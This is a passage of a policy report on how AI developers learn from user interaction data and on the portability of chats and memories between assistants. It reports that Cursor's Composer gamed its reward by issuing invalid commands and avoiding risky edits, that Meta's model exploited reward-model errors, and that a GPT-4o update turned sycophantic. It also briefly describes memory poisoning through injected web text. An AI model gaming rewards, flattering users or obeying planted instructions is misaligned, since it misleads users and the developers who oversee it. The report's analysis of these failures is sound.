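Cursor applies the same approach to Composer, an agent that carries out programming tasks in several steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from live use, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks that it has not become worse, and releases it.

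In an A/B test, programmers kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. If these are relative changes, a programmer who used to keep 80 of every 100 edits would now keep about 82. The agent also responded 10.3% faster. These are small improvements, but a company that can release a new version several times a day can look for many of them.

A large user base makes this cycle faster. Individual reactions are so noisy that Cursor needs large batches of data to make progress. If collecting a batch takes four of the five hours, a rival with a hundredth of the traffic would need 400 hours, or almost 17 days, to collect as much.

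Live training can also reward the wrong behaviour. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward.

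Training on live use still only supplements training in simulation. Cursor trains its coding models mainly in simulated environments, where software can set a task and check the result. But Jackson and colleagues write that "it's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it."

### What Meta gained from its chatbots

Meta released eight new versions of its character model after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of them increased engagement in A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them.

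More engaging models do not necessarily give better answers. Meta had already optimised the last version before the launch for engaging conversation, and it scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model it was based on. A lower score like this would matter in an assistant that people use for work, though it hardly matters to someone chatting with a fictional character.

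Much of the progress also came before Meta had large-scale data from the public. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 7.5% in the seventh, the last before the launch, and then to 5.8% in the eighth. Before the launch, Meta had run only small tests with public users and relied mostly on internal testers and paid reviewers.

Meta still relied mainly on paid reviewers for rewards after the launch because it found several problems with users' signals. People often ignore a useful clarifying question and give a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so a model that learns from ratings may stop asking such questions. They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or saying good night, which rewards flattery. Meta therefore used predicted ratings and replies only to help choose examples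 for fine-tuning.

A reward model trained on user traffic can mislead its developer. Meta's reward model rated the twelfth version of its chat model above the previous one 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. But active users engaged with the new version 2.9% less, and occasional use hardly changed. Training had exploited errors in the reward model instead of improving the conversations. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

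### When approval made ChatGPT worse

OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

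The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, a frank answer might score 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for the rest, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.84 to 0.72. If quality counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.72.

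The usual checks did not prevent the release. The model did well on standard tests, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user data. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so ratings were not the only possible cause. Still, the episode shows a weakness in the data feedback loop. Having more users helps a developer average out random errors in ratings, but if people consistently prefer flattery, more ratings will only measure that preference more precisely. A smaller rival that relied on careful expert testing could have avoided the mistake.

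### Do users' corrections improve a chatbot?

Corrections should be more informative than ratings, because they often explain what was wrong, but researchers disagree about how much models can learn from corrections. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) collected conversations in which people were dissatisfied with an answer. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, write better answers with and without seeing the user's complaint, then fine-tuned small models on those answers. Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison, but had a small Llama model revise its own answers.

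| Test | Before training | Trained without users' comments | Trained with users' comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: short questions written by researchers (out of 10) | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Liu and colleagues: harder requests from real users (score) | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Jin and colleagues: standard instructions (win rate) | 20.9% | 34.7% | 35.2% |
| Jin and colleagues: later requests from WildChat users (win rate) | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.0% |

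The comments helped in three of the four tests and hurt in the hardest one. In both of Jin and colleagues' tests, most of the improvement came without the comments. Even the models in the middle column learned from real users' requests, so their results don't show how a model would perform without any interaction data.

Training on users' corrections improved results on WildChat requests by 23.4 percentage points when Jin and colleagues first removed low-quality examples, but by only 2.5 points when they didn't. Some feedback is harmful. Liu and colleagues found that people sometimes praised a chatbot for answering a request it should have refused, so training on praise could teach it to answer such requests.

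Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from corrections without a reward model or a rewritten answer. They compare how likely the model considers each word of its answer before and after it sees the user's next message:

signal = ln(probability after seeing the reply / probability before)

A user might ask a model for a yes or no, get a full sentence, and complain. If adding the complaint to the model's input lowers the probability of the first unnecessary word from 50% to 5%, the training signal for that word is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely next time.

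The researchers applied this method to four small models, using 14,000 conversations. On a standard test of how well models follow instructions, the model that improved most rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on difficult programming and mathematics questions fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. The other three gained about 1 to 3 points on the instruction test and did not get noticeably worse on any other.

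The four models learned from people's conversations with OpenAI's models, so a developer can learn something from reactions to another company's assistant, even if reactions to its own would be better. This is the most direct evidence that bulk data sharing could help a rival chatbot, although the gains were mostly modest and the four models were small.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that earlier studies underestimated the value of user feedback because they relied on AI judges. They asked models to improve answers that real users had criticised, with and without showing them the criticism. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a strong model and from 26% to 53% for a weak one. When only the answer written with the criticism had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that answer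 34% of the time for the strong model and 54% for the weak one.

This result seriously challenges the finding that feedback is too noisy, but it does not settle the question. The experiment tested whether a model could repair one answer after reading a complaint, not whether training on many complaints would improve its answers to other people. Another AI model rated whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its ratings agreed only weakly with those of human reviewers.

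Two of their other results bear on market concentration. Feedback improved the stronger model by 19 percentage points, compared with 27 for the weaker one, because the stronger model could already fix more of the problems without it. If this pattern continues, user corrections will matter less as models improve. They also found that only about 48% of the feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest reflected personal preferences, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. About half of what people reveal by correcting an assistant may therefore help it learn about that particular user, who could in principle take that learning to another provider.

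### What can replace user data

A developer with few users can pay people to compare answers or write good ones. The developer pays for every example, but chooses the questions and can check the work. Paid reviewers also disagree with one another. Meta's preference model picked the same answer as its reviewers about 71% of the time when all three had agreed. It matched a single reviewer chosen at random only about 60% of the time, and training had barely improved that second figure.

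Paid judgements also go out of date. Meta trained a preference model on data up to September 2024. The model agreed with reviewers on 72.5% of the comparisons in that month's batch but only 57.2% in the next batch, where guessing would give 50%. A newcomer would have to keep paying for new comparisons, while an established company can draw fresh conversations from its own users.

Automatic testing is a cheaper substitute for learning from users in programming, because software can run the code and check whether it works. A developer with enough computing power can generate thousands of tasks and train on the results without involving users. GitHub took a related approach for a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. It built an automatic grader to judge suggestions, which let it train on a large amount of unlabelled code.

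Developers can also create artificial feedback. Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out errors in mathematical solutions without correcting them. Training on these conversations raised a small model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Simulation works well here because a mathematical error is a matter of fact. It is less convincing for tone or taste, because the developer would first have to know what people like.

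Finally, a developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. It was the most reliable method in Liu and colleagues' experiments. One small model's score on the harder test rose from −19 to 56 when it was trained on GPT-4o mini's answers to randomly chosen requests, but only to 32 when those answers took users' complaints into account. Distillation is more useful for catching up with a leading developer than for overtaking it, and the leader can restrict its use. Jin and colleagues, for example, replaced all of ChatGPT's answers in WildChat with Llama's to avoid training on OpenAI's output.

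A rival can also start from a model another company has released openly. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, the company built its model of that name on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. So Cursor did not have to match the leaders' early training before it could use its own interaction data.

### Has the company with the most users pulled ahead?

OpenAI had about 85% of American chatbot use in late 2024, but by 2026 it had not pulled away from its competitors on a test of realistic programming tasks, as it should have if interaction data gave a lasting advantage in quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 64.3%, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. At default settings, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 59.2%. Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%.

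Cursor designed the test, so its own model's score deserves some caution, but Cursor had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI. The result covers only programming, where developers learn little from conversations about recipes or holidays and automatic checks can replace much of the user data. It shows that a large lead in chatbot users does not guarantee a lead in coding. OpenAI could still have an advantage in everyday conversation, where success is harder to measure.

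The evidence partly supports the economists who expect data to concentrate markets. Prüfer and Schottmüller assume that only recent data are useful, which is close to what Cursor and Meta found. They also assume that a weaker firm has no other source of data. This assumption fits AI least well, because rivals can use paid reviewers, automatic checks and open models to improve without first winning users. Hagiu and Wright emphasize diminishing returns, which fits the finding that stronger models gain less from corrections. But nobody has published the measurement that matters most for AI, which is how much more a chatbot learns from ten million users than from ten thousand. Jin and colleagues found that conversations from 1,268 people were more useful than the same amount of data from ten, but even a small company can attract that many users.

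Others argue that computing power and capital matter more than user data. Cursor's experience partly supports this view. It had hundreds of millions of daily requests to learn from, yet it relied on another company's base model until it got access to more computing power. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work, and Cursor is now training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware. With more computing power, developers can also run more simulated tasks to replace some user data.

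Distribution, the ability to put a product in front of people, can give a company an advantage even before it has interaction data. Meta could offer its characters to people who already used Instagram and WhatsApp, and it soon had millions of conversations to learn from. A rival with an equally good model but no such apps would have had to attract users first. This fits Radsch's argument about control over future data.

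User data should matter most where people can easily tell whether an answer is good but software cannot. For example, a computer can check whether code runs, but not whether a programmer wanted a suggestion at that moment. People, but not software, can also easily assess much of an assistant's tone and judgement. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents work for hours and people judge the finished result. It is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would learn how each organisation writes code and so make it harder for that organisation to switch to another provider.

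## Moving chat history and memory between AI assistants

People who leave an AI assistant can usually download their conversations, but they may miss its memory more. This memory consists of the facts and preferences the assistant stores about a user and applies in later conversations, such as a job title or a dislike of long answers. It is a form of within-user learning, so losing it is a switching cost. By autumn 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let people import some of this material from a competitor, although Article 20 of the GDPR does not require any company to accept it.

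### What a user can take

Most major chatbots let people download their chats, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). ChatGPT and Claude users request an export in their settings and get a download link by email. Meta supplies Meta AI data as HTML, which people can read in a browser, or as JSON for software. It can also send the data to an outside service at intervals the user chooses, which comes close to continuous access. The download link for a file can take up to 30 days to arrive.

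Memory is harder to move than chat history because it may come from several sources. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Someone who copies only the saved memories misses much of what shapes ChatGPT's answers. They also cannot export a live connection to their mailbox, though they may be able to set up a new one.

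Assistants also differ in how they use past conversations. In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison explained in *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”* that ChatGPT added details of earlier conversations to the start of every new one. Claude, at least for individual subscribers, started each conversation without them and searched old chats when the user asked. At that point, Claude had only chats to export, not a profile. Anthropic has since given Claude a list of stored memories.

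Developers may also hold conclusions about users that those users never see. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who used to run Microsoft's Bing, on an early memory feature. The team had planned to let people view and edit their profiles, but hid the profiles after users objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies".

### Asking the old assistant for a summary

According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, users of its import tool copy a ready-made prompt into their old assistant to request every stored memory and anything else it has learned about them. This includes their instructions, personal details, projects and corrections, in their own words where possible. They then paste the reply into Claude's settings. Claude extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries, which users can check.

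This method needs no agreement between the companies. The old assistant's developer could block it only by preventing the assistant from giving users the information it has about them, which would be hard to justify.

The quality of the import depends on the old assistant's answer. In its prompt, Anthropic tells the assistant not to summarise or omit anything and to confirm that the list is complete, but a model may overlook a memory and still confirm that nothing is missing. Claude then drops some of what it receives. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude focuses on work and may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

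Suppose the old assistant has stored 200 facts about a user and lists 90% of them, and Claude keeps 80% of those. Claude ends up with 144 facts, and the user has to compare two long lists to find the 56 that are missing. One of the missing facts could be a nut allergy, which matters more than any number of formatting preferences.

### Uploading the whole archive

Google introduced two import methods for Gemini on 26 March 2026. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) describes a prompt much like Anthropic's and a tool that accepts a ZIP file of past chats. Gemini adds the imported chats to the user's list, where the user can search or continue them. Google limits imports to 5 GB per file and five files a day (*Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*).

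An archive keeps details that a summary would leave out, such as which hotels someone compared for a trip to Barcelona and which neighbourhood they chose, where a summary might record only that they like city breaks. But the upload transfers only the text of chats. Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini* says that project files, and images and files generated in the old app, do not transfer. A designer who spent a year refining logos with an assistant would keep the discussion but lose any logos they had not saved separately.

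The uploaded file also doesn't update, so someone who keeps using both assistants has to download and upload a new one whenever they want to add their latest chats to Gemini. Even with identical chats, Gemini may infer different things about the user than the old assistant did, because it is a different model.

Google restricted its Gemini import tools to adults with personal accounts, and in spring 2026 did not offer them in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Europeans had a legal right to take their chats out of ChatGPT but could not use these tools to move them into Gemini.

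### OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft

OpenAI's "Import from another agent" feature is for people who use AI agents for programming and office work. It accepts material only from Cursor and from Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork. According to the newsletter GenAI Unplugged, it converts instruction files, settings, project folders and reusable skills into OpenAI's equivalents, along with Claude Code's project memories and the last 30 days of chats. Thirty days of chats is about 4% of the history of someone who has chatted at a steady rate for two years.

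The tool can also keep importing changes after the first transfer. The technology site KOCPC reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had not yet said which kinds of data would update automatically.

Meta, like Google, now accepts chat files from other services, according to Tech and Social Cohesion. Microsoft does not appear to offer a comparable import for Copilot. In November 2025, Worcester State University's *Exporting ChatGPT Data and Using it in Gemini and CoPilot* said that neither Gemini nor Copilot could import ChatGPT conversations, and suggested giving them old chats as background. Copilot's memory includes details inferred from chats, and users can ask Copilot what it knows about them, according to Microsoft Learn. They could copy the reply into another assistant.

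### One account under the GDPR

Suppose Ana, a nurse in Ghent, has used an assistant for two years under a contract with its developer. The table shows how Article 20's distinction between supplied, observed and inferred data applies to her account.

| Item | Example | Does Article 20 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and uploaded files | Her CV and a request to improve it | Yes |
| Instructions and memories she asked it to save | "Remember that I'm vegetarian" | Yes |
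| Ratings | A thumbs-down on a recipe | Probably, since she gave it deliberately |
| Records of behaviour | A log showing that she copied an answer | Yes on the regulators' reading, no on the narrow one |
| Answers | The rewritten CV | Disputed |
| Memories the assistant wrote itself | "Works night shifts and prefers short answers" | Disputed |
| Inferred traits | "Probably looking for a new job" | No |

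*Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026), a post on the blog The AI Downside, concludes that the right to data portability often doesn't cover an assistant's answers, because the system generated them and the user did not provide them. That follows the regulators' general approach, but Ana could reply that the rewritten CV consists mostly of facts she supplied. A conversation is also of little use without the answers. In practice, the developers' own export tools let people take whole conversations, so this dispute would matter most if a company began to withhold the answers.

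Excluding inferred data may also do less harm with AI assistants than with other services. A bank's customer cannot reconstruct a credit score from their own records, but if Ana moves all her prompts, a capable new assistant can work out that she works nights and may want a new job. The incumbent in Lam and Liu's model gains an advantage by keeping its inferences, but that advantage shrinks when a rival can draw much the same inferences from the raw chats.

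Ana can also use the GDPR's separate right of access to ask what the developer has inferred about her.

### Whether the new developer may train on imported chats

Article 20 of the GDPR lets Ana move her data but does not specify what the recipient may do with it. Google says it uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models, and that users can delete those chats. In the EU, a developer would need its own legal basis under the GDPR to use imported chats this way.

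Chat histories are also harder to move because they contain information about other people. Ana's chats may describe an argument with her sister, who has not agreed to the transfer or use of that information. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, a company receiving ported data may not use information about third parties for its own purposes. Training a model for all users appears to be one of those purposes. A developer could filter out passages about other people, but they are very common in personal conversations.

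OpenAI's terms prohibit users from developing competing models with ChatGPT's output, which includes the answers in exported chats. It is unclear how far this prohibition binds a competitor that receives the output from a user who only wanted to keep their old chats.

### Gatekeeper rules and AI assistants

The Digital Markets Act would give users a stronger right if it applied to chatbots, since Article 6(9) requires continuous, real-time access to their data. The Act lets the Commission designate virtual assistants, but in early 2026 campaigners were still urging it to use that power on chatbots. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* reports that the Open Markets Institute and others asked the Commission, during its review of the Act, to designate both virtual assistants and chatbots.

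The EU's Digital Markets Act normally presumes that a service is important enough to regulate if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year who reach customers through it. ChatGPT has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, far above the first threshold. The second threshold suits app stores better than chatbots, but it will become easier to meet as companies start selling things inside assistants.

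Article 6(9) might already cover Gemini, because the Commission considers Gemini another way to use Google Search, which it has already designated. If that view holds, Gemini's users, unlike users of ChatGPT or Claude, could argue that they are entitled to continuous access to their chats without a new designation.

### Business customers and the Data Act

Companies in the EU may have better exit rights than individuals. The Data Act's rules on switching between "data processing services", which have applied since September 2025, cover cloud storage and much online software. An assistant that a company rents for its staff probably qualifies. The contract must let the company leave with no more than two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. From 12 January 2027, providers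 may not charge for switching.

The data a company can export include what its staff entered and what the service produced, so the Act is clearer than Article 20 about whether an assistant's answers are covered. Providers can still withhold their trade secrets. If a provider had adjusted its model using 50,000 corrections from a law firm's lawyers, the firm could take the corrections but probably not the adjusted model. The new provider would have to train its own model on the same corrections. This partly answers Hagiu's question about how easily a company could move a customised ChatGPT to Claude.

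Business users also have fewer ready-made import tools. Google's tools exclude work accounts, though companies can use Anthropic's memory import. Chats in a personal Claude account do not transfer to an employer's workspace, according to a TechIntelPro report on the launch of a product marketed as a solution to this problem.

### American state law

American states have written many AI bills and several portability bills, but they have mostly kept the two subjects separate. State legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025, by the Data Transfer Initiative's count. Utah's Digital Choice Act imposes substantial portability duties on social media services, and several other states have proposed similar laws. In March 2026, the Data Transfer Initiative expected that states might eventually combine the two subjects.

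General privacy laws already apply to some chats. California's privacy law lets people obtain the personal information a company has collected about them, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this includes inferences the company has drawn. Under that interpretation, a Californian could ask for the kind of inferred trait that Article 20 would leave out of Ana's export, though, as with Article 20, no company would have to import it.

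### How much memory keeps people where they are

The Data Transfer Initiative argues in *AI & Data Portability* that someone who has spent years adjusting an assistant's tone and teaching it their preferences risks becoming trapped by their own data. How serious this is depends on what they would gain by moving. Suppose a rival would be worth €3 a month more to a user who values their time at €12 an hour, but teaching it what the old assistant knew would take five hours. Switching would cost them €60 in time and take 20 months to pay off. If importing their data saved four of those hours, switching would pay off in four months.

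The saving would be much smaller for a person who mostly asks unrelated factual questions, since a new assistant could answer these just as well without knowing anything about the person. Memory should therefore deter heavy users most from switching, and their interaction data and subscriptions are also worth the most to a developer.

Events in early 2026 suggest that memory does not keep every user from switching assistants. After OpenAI signed a contract with the US Department of Defense in February, more than 2.5 million people pledged to cancel ChatGPT, and Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps on 1 March, according to the blog of YouMind, a software company. These people were reacting to news rather than comparing products, and Anthropic was offering its memory import at the time. Some who pledged may not have cancelled, and 2.5 million is less than 0.3% of the 900 million weekly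 users that ChatGPT had around then.

Imports have not visibly weakened ChatGPT's lead either. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in late September, a third more than in the spring, although this total may include products other than ChatGPT. AI use was growing quickly, so ChatGPT could have grown even if imports had helped some users leave for rivals. The announcements by Google and Anthropic do not include the number of people who had used their import tools.

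Many people may not need to switch, because they can use two assistants side by side. In early 2026 Gemini had 750 million monthly users, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground*. Adding ChatGPT's 900 million gives 1.65 billion, but this counts anyone who used both twice. If 1.3 billion different people had used at least one of them, at least 350 million would have used both. For these people, memory affects which assistant they ask next more than whether they cancel a subscription. They will tend to ask the one that has more information about them, which gives it still more.

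### Why companies accept rivals' data unasked

Most of the online services that researchers tested in 2020 had no way to import data. AI developers have more reason to offer imports, partly because the tools have become easier to build. A language model can read a plain-text summary from any source, so Anthropic needed little more than a prompt and a text box for its import tool.

The other reason is that an import tool helps only the company that builds it. It makes it easier for people to join that company but not for its own customers to leave. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* is aimed at people who have spent months teaching another assistant how they work. Winning them this way costs a challenger less than the low introductory prices in Hagiu and Wright's model, because the user supplies the data and the old assistant writes the summary.

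OpenAI's choices fit this explanation. It has the most chatbot users, so it has little to gain from importing ordinary chats. It imports instead from Claude Code and Cursor, its established rivals in coding.

A company as large as Google has other motives for accepting imported chats. They give it training data and detailed information about what people want, and MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) predicted a substantial impact for advertisers. With permission, Gemini can also draw on a user's Gmail, photos and search history, which Google can then combine with what the person told ChatGPT. A tool that makes switching easier can therefore add to the data advantage of one of the largest companies. Even a clear leader might accept imports if it expected to gain more users than it lost. Verizon, for example, gained market share after number portability.

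A market leader also has reasons to keep exports working. People may confide more in an assistant they know they can leave, and voluntary exports weaken the case for a law. Neither reason would hold if customers began to leave in large numbers. The Data Transfer Initiative hopes users will still be able to export their raw data but says it "cannot be certain".

### Standards and the risks of a full archive

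The Data Transfer Initiative wants direct transfers between assistants, which remain rare, to replace copying and uploading. It has written a common format for conversations, the AI Conversation Schema, which covers messages, context and metadata. It also worked with the AI company Inflection on a data model for chat histories. Its principles would cover the personal data used to customise an assistant, but not training data or model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The proposals are meant to make switching easier, and would leave companies with what they have learned across users. This limit suits the large companies that founded the Initiative, although it also follows from the aim of moving one person's data at a time.

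*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) proposes storing a user's conversations and summaries in a separate hub that the user chooses. Every assistant would read from the hub and write to it through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI applications to outside data. The user could then change assistants without moving anything. The paper suggests that, if such hubs do not catch on, companies that lock in users' context should face penalties.

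Easier transfers also carry larger risks, because a chat archive can contain details of a health scare, a job search and a family quarrel in one readable file. Tech and Social Cohesion points out that in a conflict zone, having such a file on a phone could endanger its owner at a checkpoint. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, has built a tool called Selective Memory that flags sensitive conversations in a ChatGPT or Claude export and lets the user remove or edit them before uploading the rest. It runs on the user's own computer, but users must first install the programming language Python, which will put most of them off.

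Imported memories can also contain instructions that the user never wrote. Security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, whom Willison quotes, warn that a summary of a conversation includes any malicious text hidden in that conversation. If a web page had caused the old assistant to record that its user always wants to buy from a certain shop, the import could pass that false preference to the new assistant.

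The Data Transfer Initiative worries most about the recipients of transferred data. People already give agents such as OpenClaw their local files and passwords, much as bank customers once gave passwords to budgeting apps. The Initiative's Trust Registry checks whether companies that receive data store it securely and tell users truthfully what they will do with it, and the Initiative is working to extend these checks to AI. Vetting would make direct transfers safer, but overly burdensome vetting can keep small companies out or, as in Australian open banking, give companies a reason to keep collecting passwords.

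## What the cases imply for a rule on AI interaction data

The data transferred under earlier rules ranged from a single phone number to a log of millions of searches, and researchers have been able to measure the results of only some of those rules.

| Case | What moves | Who starts the transfer | Continuous? | Can the recipient use it at once? | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | The number | Customer | No, one move is enough | Yes | Lower prices in most studies, mixed effects on market shares |
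| GDPR Article 20 | A file of personal data | User | No | Seldom | Very low use, no measured effect on shares or entry |
| Open banking in Britain | Account records and payments | Customer | Yes | Yes, through a common standard | One in five consumers and businesses by March 2025, effect on large banks' shares unknown |
| Australia's Consumer Data Right | Account records | Customer | Yes | Yes, once accredited, though some data were poor | 0.31% of bank customers at the end of 2023, fast growth since |
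| Brazil's Open Finance | Account records and payments | Customer | Yes | Yes | About 30 million people, no evidence yet of cheaper credit |
| Google search data, EU | Anonymised records of many people's searches | Rival | Yes, daily | After an audit | None yet, sharing due from January 2027 |
| Google search data, US | Search logs and some training data | Rival | No, at least two transfers | After certification | None yet, under appeal |
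| AI chats and memories | Conversations and stored facts | User | Mostly no | Often, because a model can read plain text | No published figures on the use of imports |

### What the working transfers had in common

Transfers worked when people got an immediate benefit, such as keeping their phone number or receiving a loan offer. Most people who used Article 20 got a file that no other service would accept. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) calls portability without compatible formats or affordable transfer "largely formal", and that description fits Article 20 well.

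Where portability worked, the recipients also had a reason to build systems to receive the data. Comparing American budgeting apps with Australia's early scheme shows that this mattered more than a legal duty. Where demand existed, an authority that set deadlines and enforced common standards made transfers faster and more reliable.

AI assistants already meet several of these conditions, so a rule needs to change less than Article 20 did to make transfers useful. It will be harder to keep the data complete and current, and to cover what a developer has learned from all its other users.

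Only the phone studies measured market shares after portability, and their results conflict on whether small operators or market leaders gained. Nobody has yet measured how moving behavioural data affects market concentration.

People also need a reason to compare providers. Giovannetti and Siciliani (2020), in *The Impact of Data Portability on Platform Competition*, point out that a current account has no renewal date, unlike an insurance policy, so nothing prompts its owner to compare banks. Britain's open banking remedy was partly meant to make that comparison easier. AI assistants have the same problem, because subscriptions renew automatically and free accounts don't expire. Exported chats could help here too, since a user could put 50 of last month's questions to a rival assistant and compare the answers before deciding whether to switch.

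### Export of chats

The simplest rule would require large developers to supply a complete chat archive on request, in a format other assistants can read. The Data Transfer Initiative has drafted such a format. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) supports such rights and standards on theoretical grounds. It argues that assistant memory raises switching costs and concentrates the market, and that strong portability weakens both effects. The paper presents this as a proposition to test, without data.

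A rule that lets users export their chats would help with within-user learning, in which a developer uses a person's past chats to serve that person better. The people who switch would gain most, along with the developer they join, which may be the market leader. The rule would do little for across-user learning, in which a developer uses many people's chats to improve its product for everyone, unless a great many people moved their chats and also let the new developer train on them.

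A portability rule for interaction data would cost little, because the largest developers already offer exports. Most of the expense would come from filling the gaps in those exports. The rule would have to explicitly cover the assistant's answers and the memories the assistant itself wrote, since it is disputed whether Article 20 of the GDPR covers either. It should also set a deadline of days instead of a month. Requiring developers to accept imports seems unnecessary while they are competing to offer them, and it would burden small developers.

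Governments could achieve some data portability without new legislation. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* suggests that public buyers require exportable logs, documented interfaces and credible exit arrangements. A health service buying an AI assistant for 100,000 staff could insist on all three, and the supplier could then easily offer them to other customers.

### Continuous access with the user's permission

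In *Data Portability Revisited*, Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) think that moving data from one company to another is too modest a goal. They want people to gather their data in a secure personal space that they control, and to run AI applications on top of it. Someone could let a health coach read their sleep records and chats for as long as the coaching was useful, then withdraw permission. One of the four authors co-founded Prifina, a company that promotes this approach. The separate hub that Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss propose is similar.

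Campaigners want the European Commission to designate chatbots under the Digital Markets Act. Designation would be another way to provide continuous access to the data, which the developer would keep.

Either version gives a rival the data for within-user learning and keeps that data up to date. Suppose someone makes a one-time export of two years of chats to a new assistant, then uses both assistants for another six months. If they keep chatting with the old one at the same rate, the new one will lack a fifth of that chat history. *The Memory Wars* (2025) describes memory as a loop within one person's history, in which personal data make the assistant more useful and greater use produces more personal data. An export gives a rival data from that loop once, whereas continuous access gives it new data every day. If users also agree to training, the rival can keep using their new conversations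 for across-user learning.

Small specialist services and people who use several assistants would gain most. A tutoring app, for example, could read a student's chats to see which explanations had failed. As with open banking, many such services would complement the leading assistant without taking users from it.

Continuous access costs much more than export, because someone has to run the interface, secure it, check recipients and help users when it fails. Australia's early experience is a reason to apply the duty only to the largest developers, and the American dispute over fees is a reason to settle the price of access at the start. A personal data space would hold chats, health records and purchases in one place, so one breach could expose all of them. The company that ran the most popular one might also become a gatekeeper itself.

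### Bulk sharing by the largest developers

Bulk sharing directly targets the advantage companies gain from across-user learning. Lam and Liu suggest that forced data sharing may help entrants train their algorithms without waiting for users to move. The plaintiffs in the American search case sought something close to this for AI when they asked for the user data behind Gemini, but the judge refused. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, the European Commission has left the sharing of Gemini data to further talks with Google.

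Truth on the Market's *Comparing the EU DMA to the Search-Query Data-Sharing Remedy* prefers the American order because the judge tied it to proven competitive harm, whereas the European duty applies before any harm is proven. A court could impose an American-style order to share chats only after finding that an AI developer had broken competition law. A European-style duty could begin earlier, but regulators would have to choose which companies it covered while market positions were still changing.

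A rule would mainly benefit mid-sized developers that already have the engineers and computing power to train on millions of conversations. The leading company would pay to prepare the data, and recipients would pay for audits and secure storage. The users whose chats were shared would bear most of the privacy risk.

The leader would also have little reason to share its data well. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* argues that a cost-based price gives Google a strong incentive to delay the search data or make them less useful, since it earns almost nothing from sharing and strengthens its rivals. It also criticises the lack of access while the price is being settled. A rule on chats could provide access during that period and let an auditor compare the shared data with the data the leader itself uses.

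A regulator would first need to know whether the data help. In the search case, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) asked the Commission to require evidence that specific data fields would bring material improvements. The same requirement would be reasonable for chat data, because no developer has published how quality grows with the number of users. A regulator could give two or three rivals a sample in a secure environment, have them train with and without it, and compare the results before ordering more sharing.

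### Voluntary pools of donated chats

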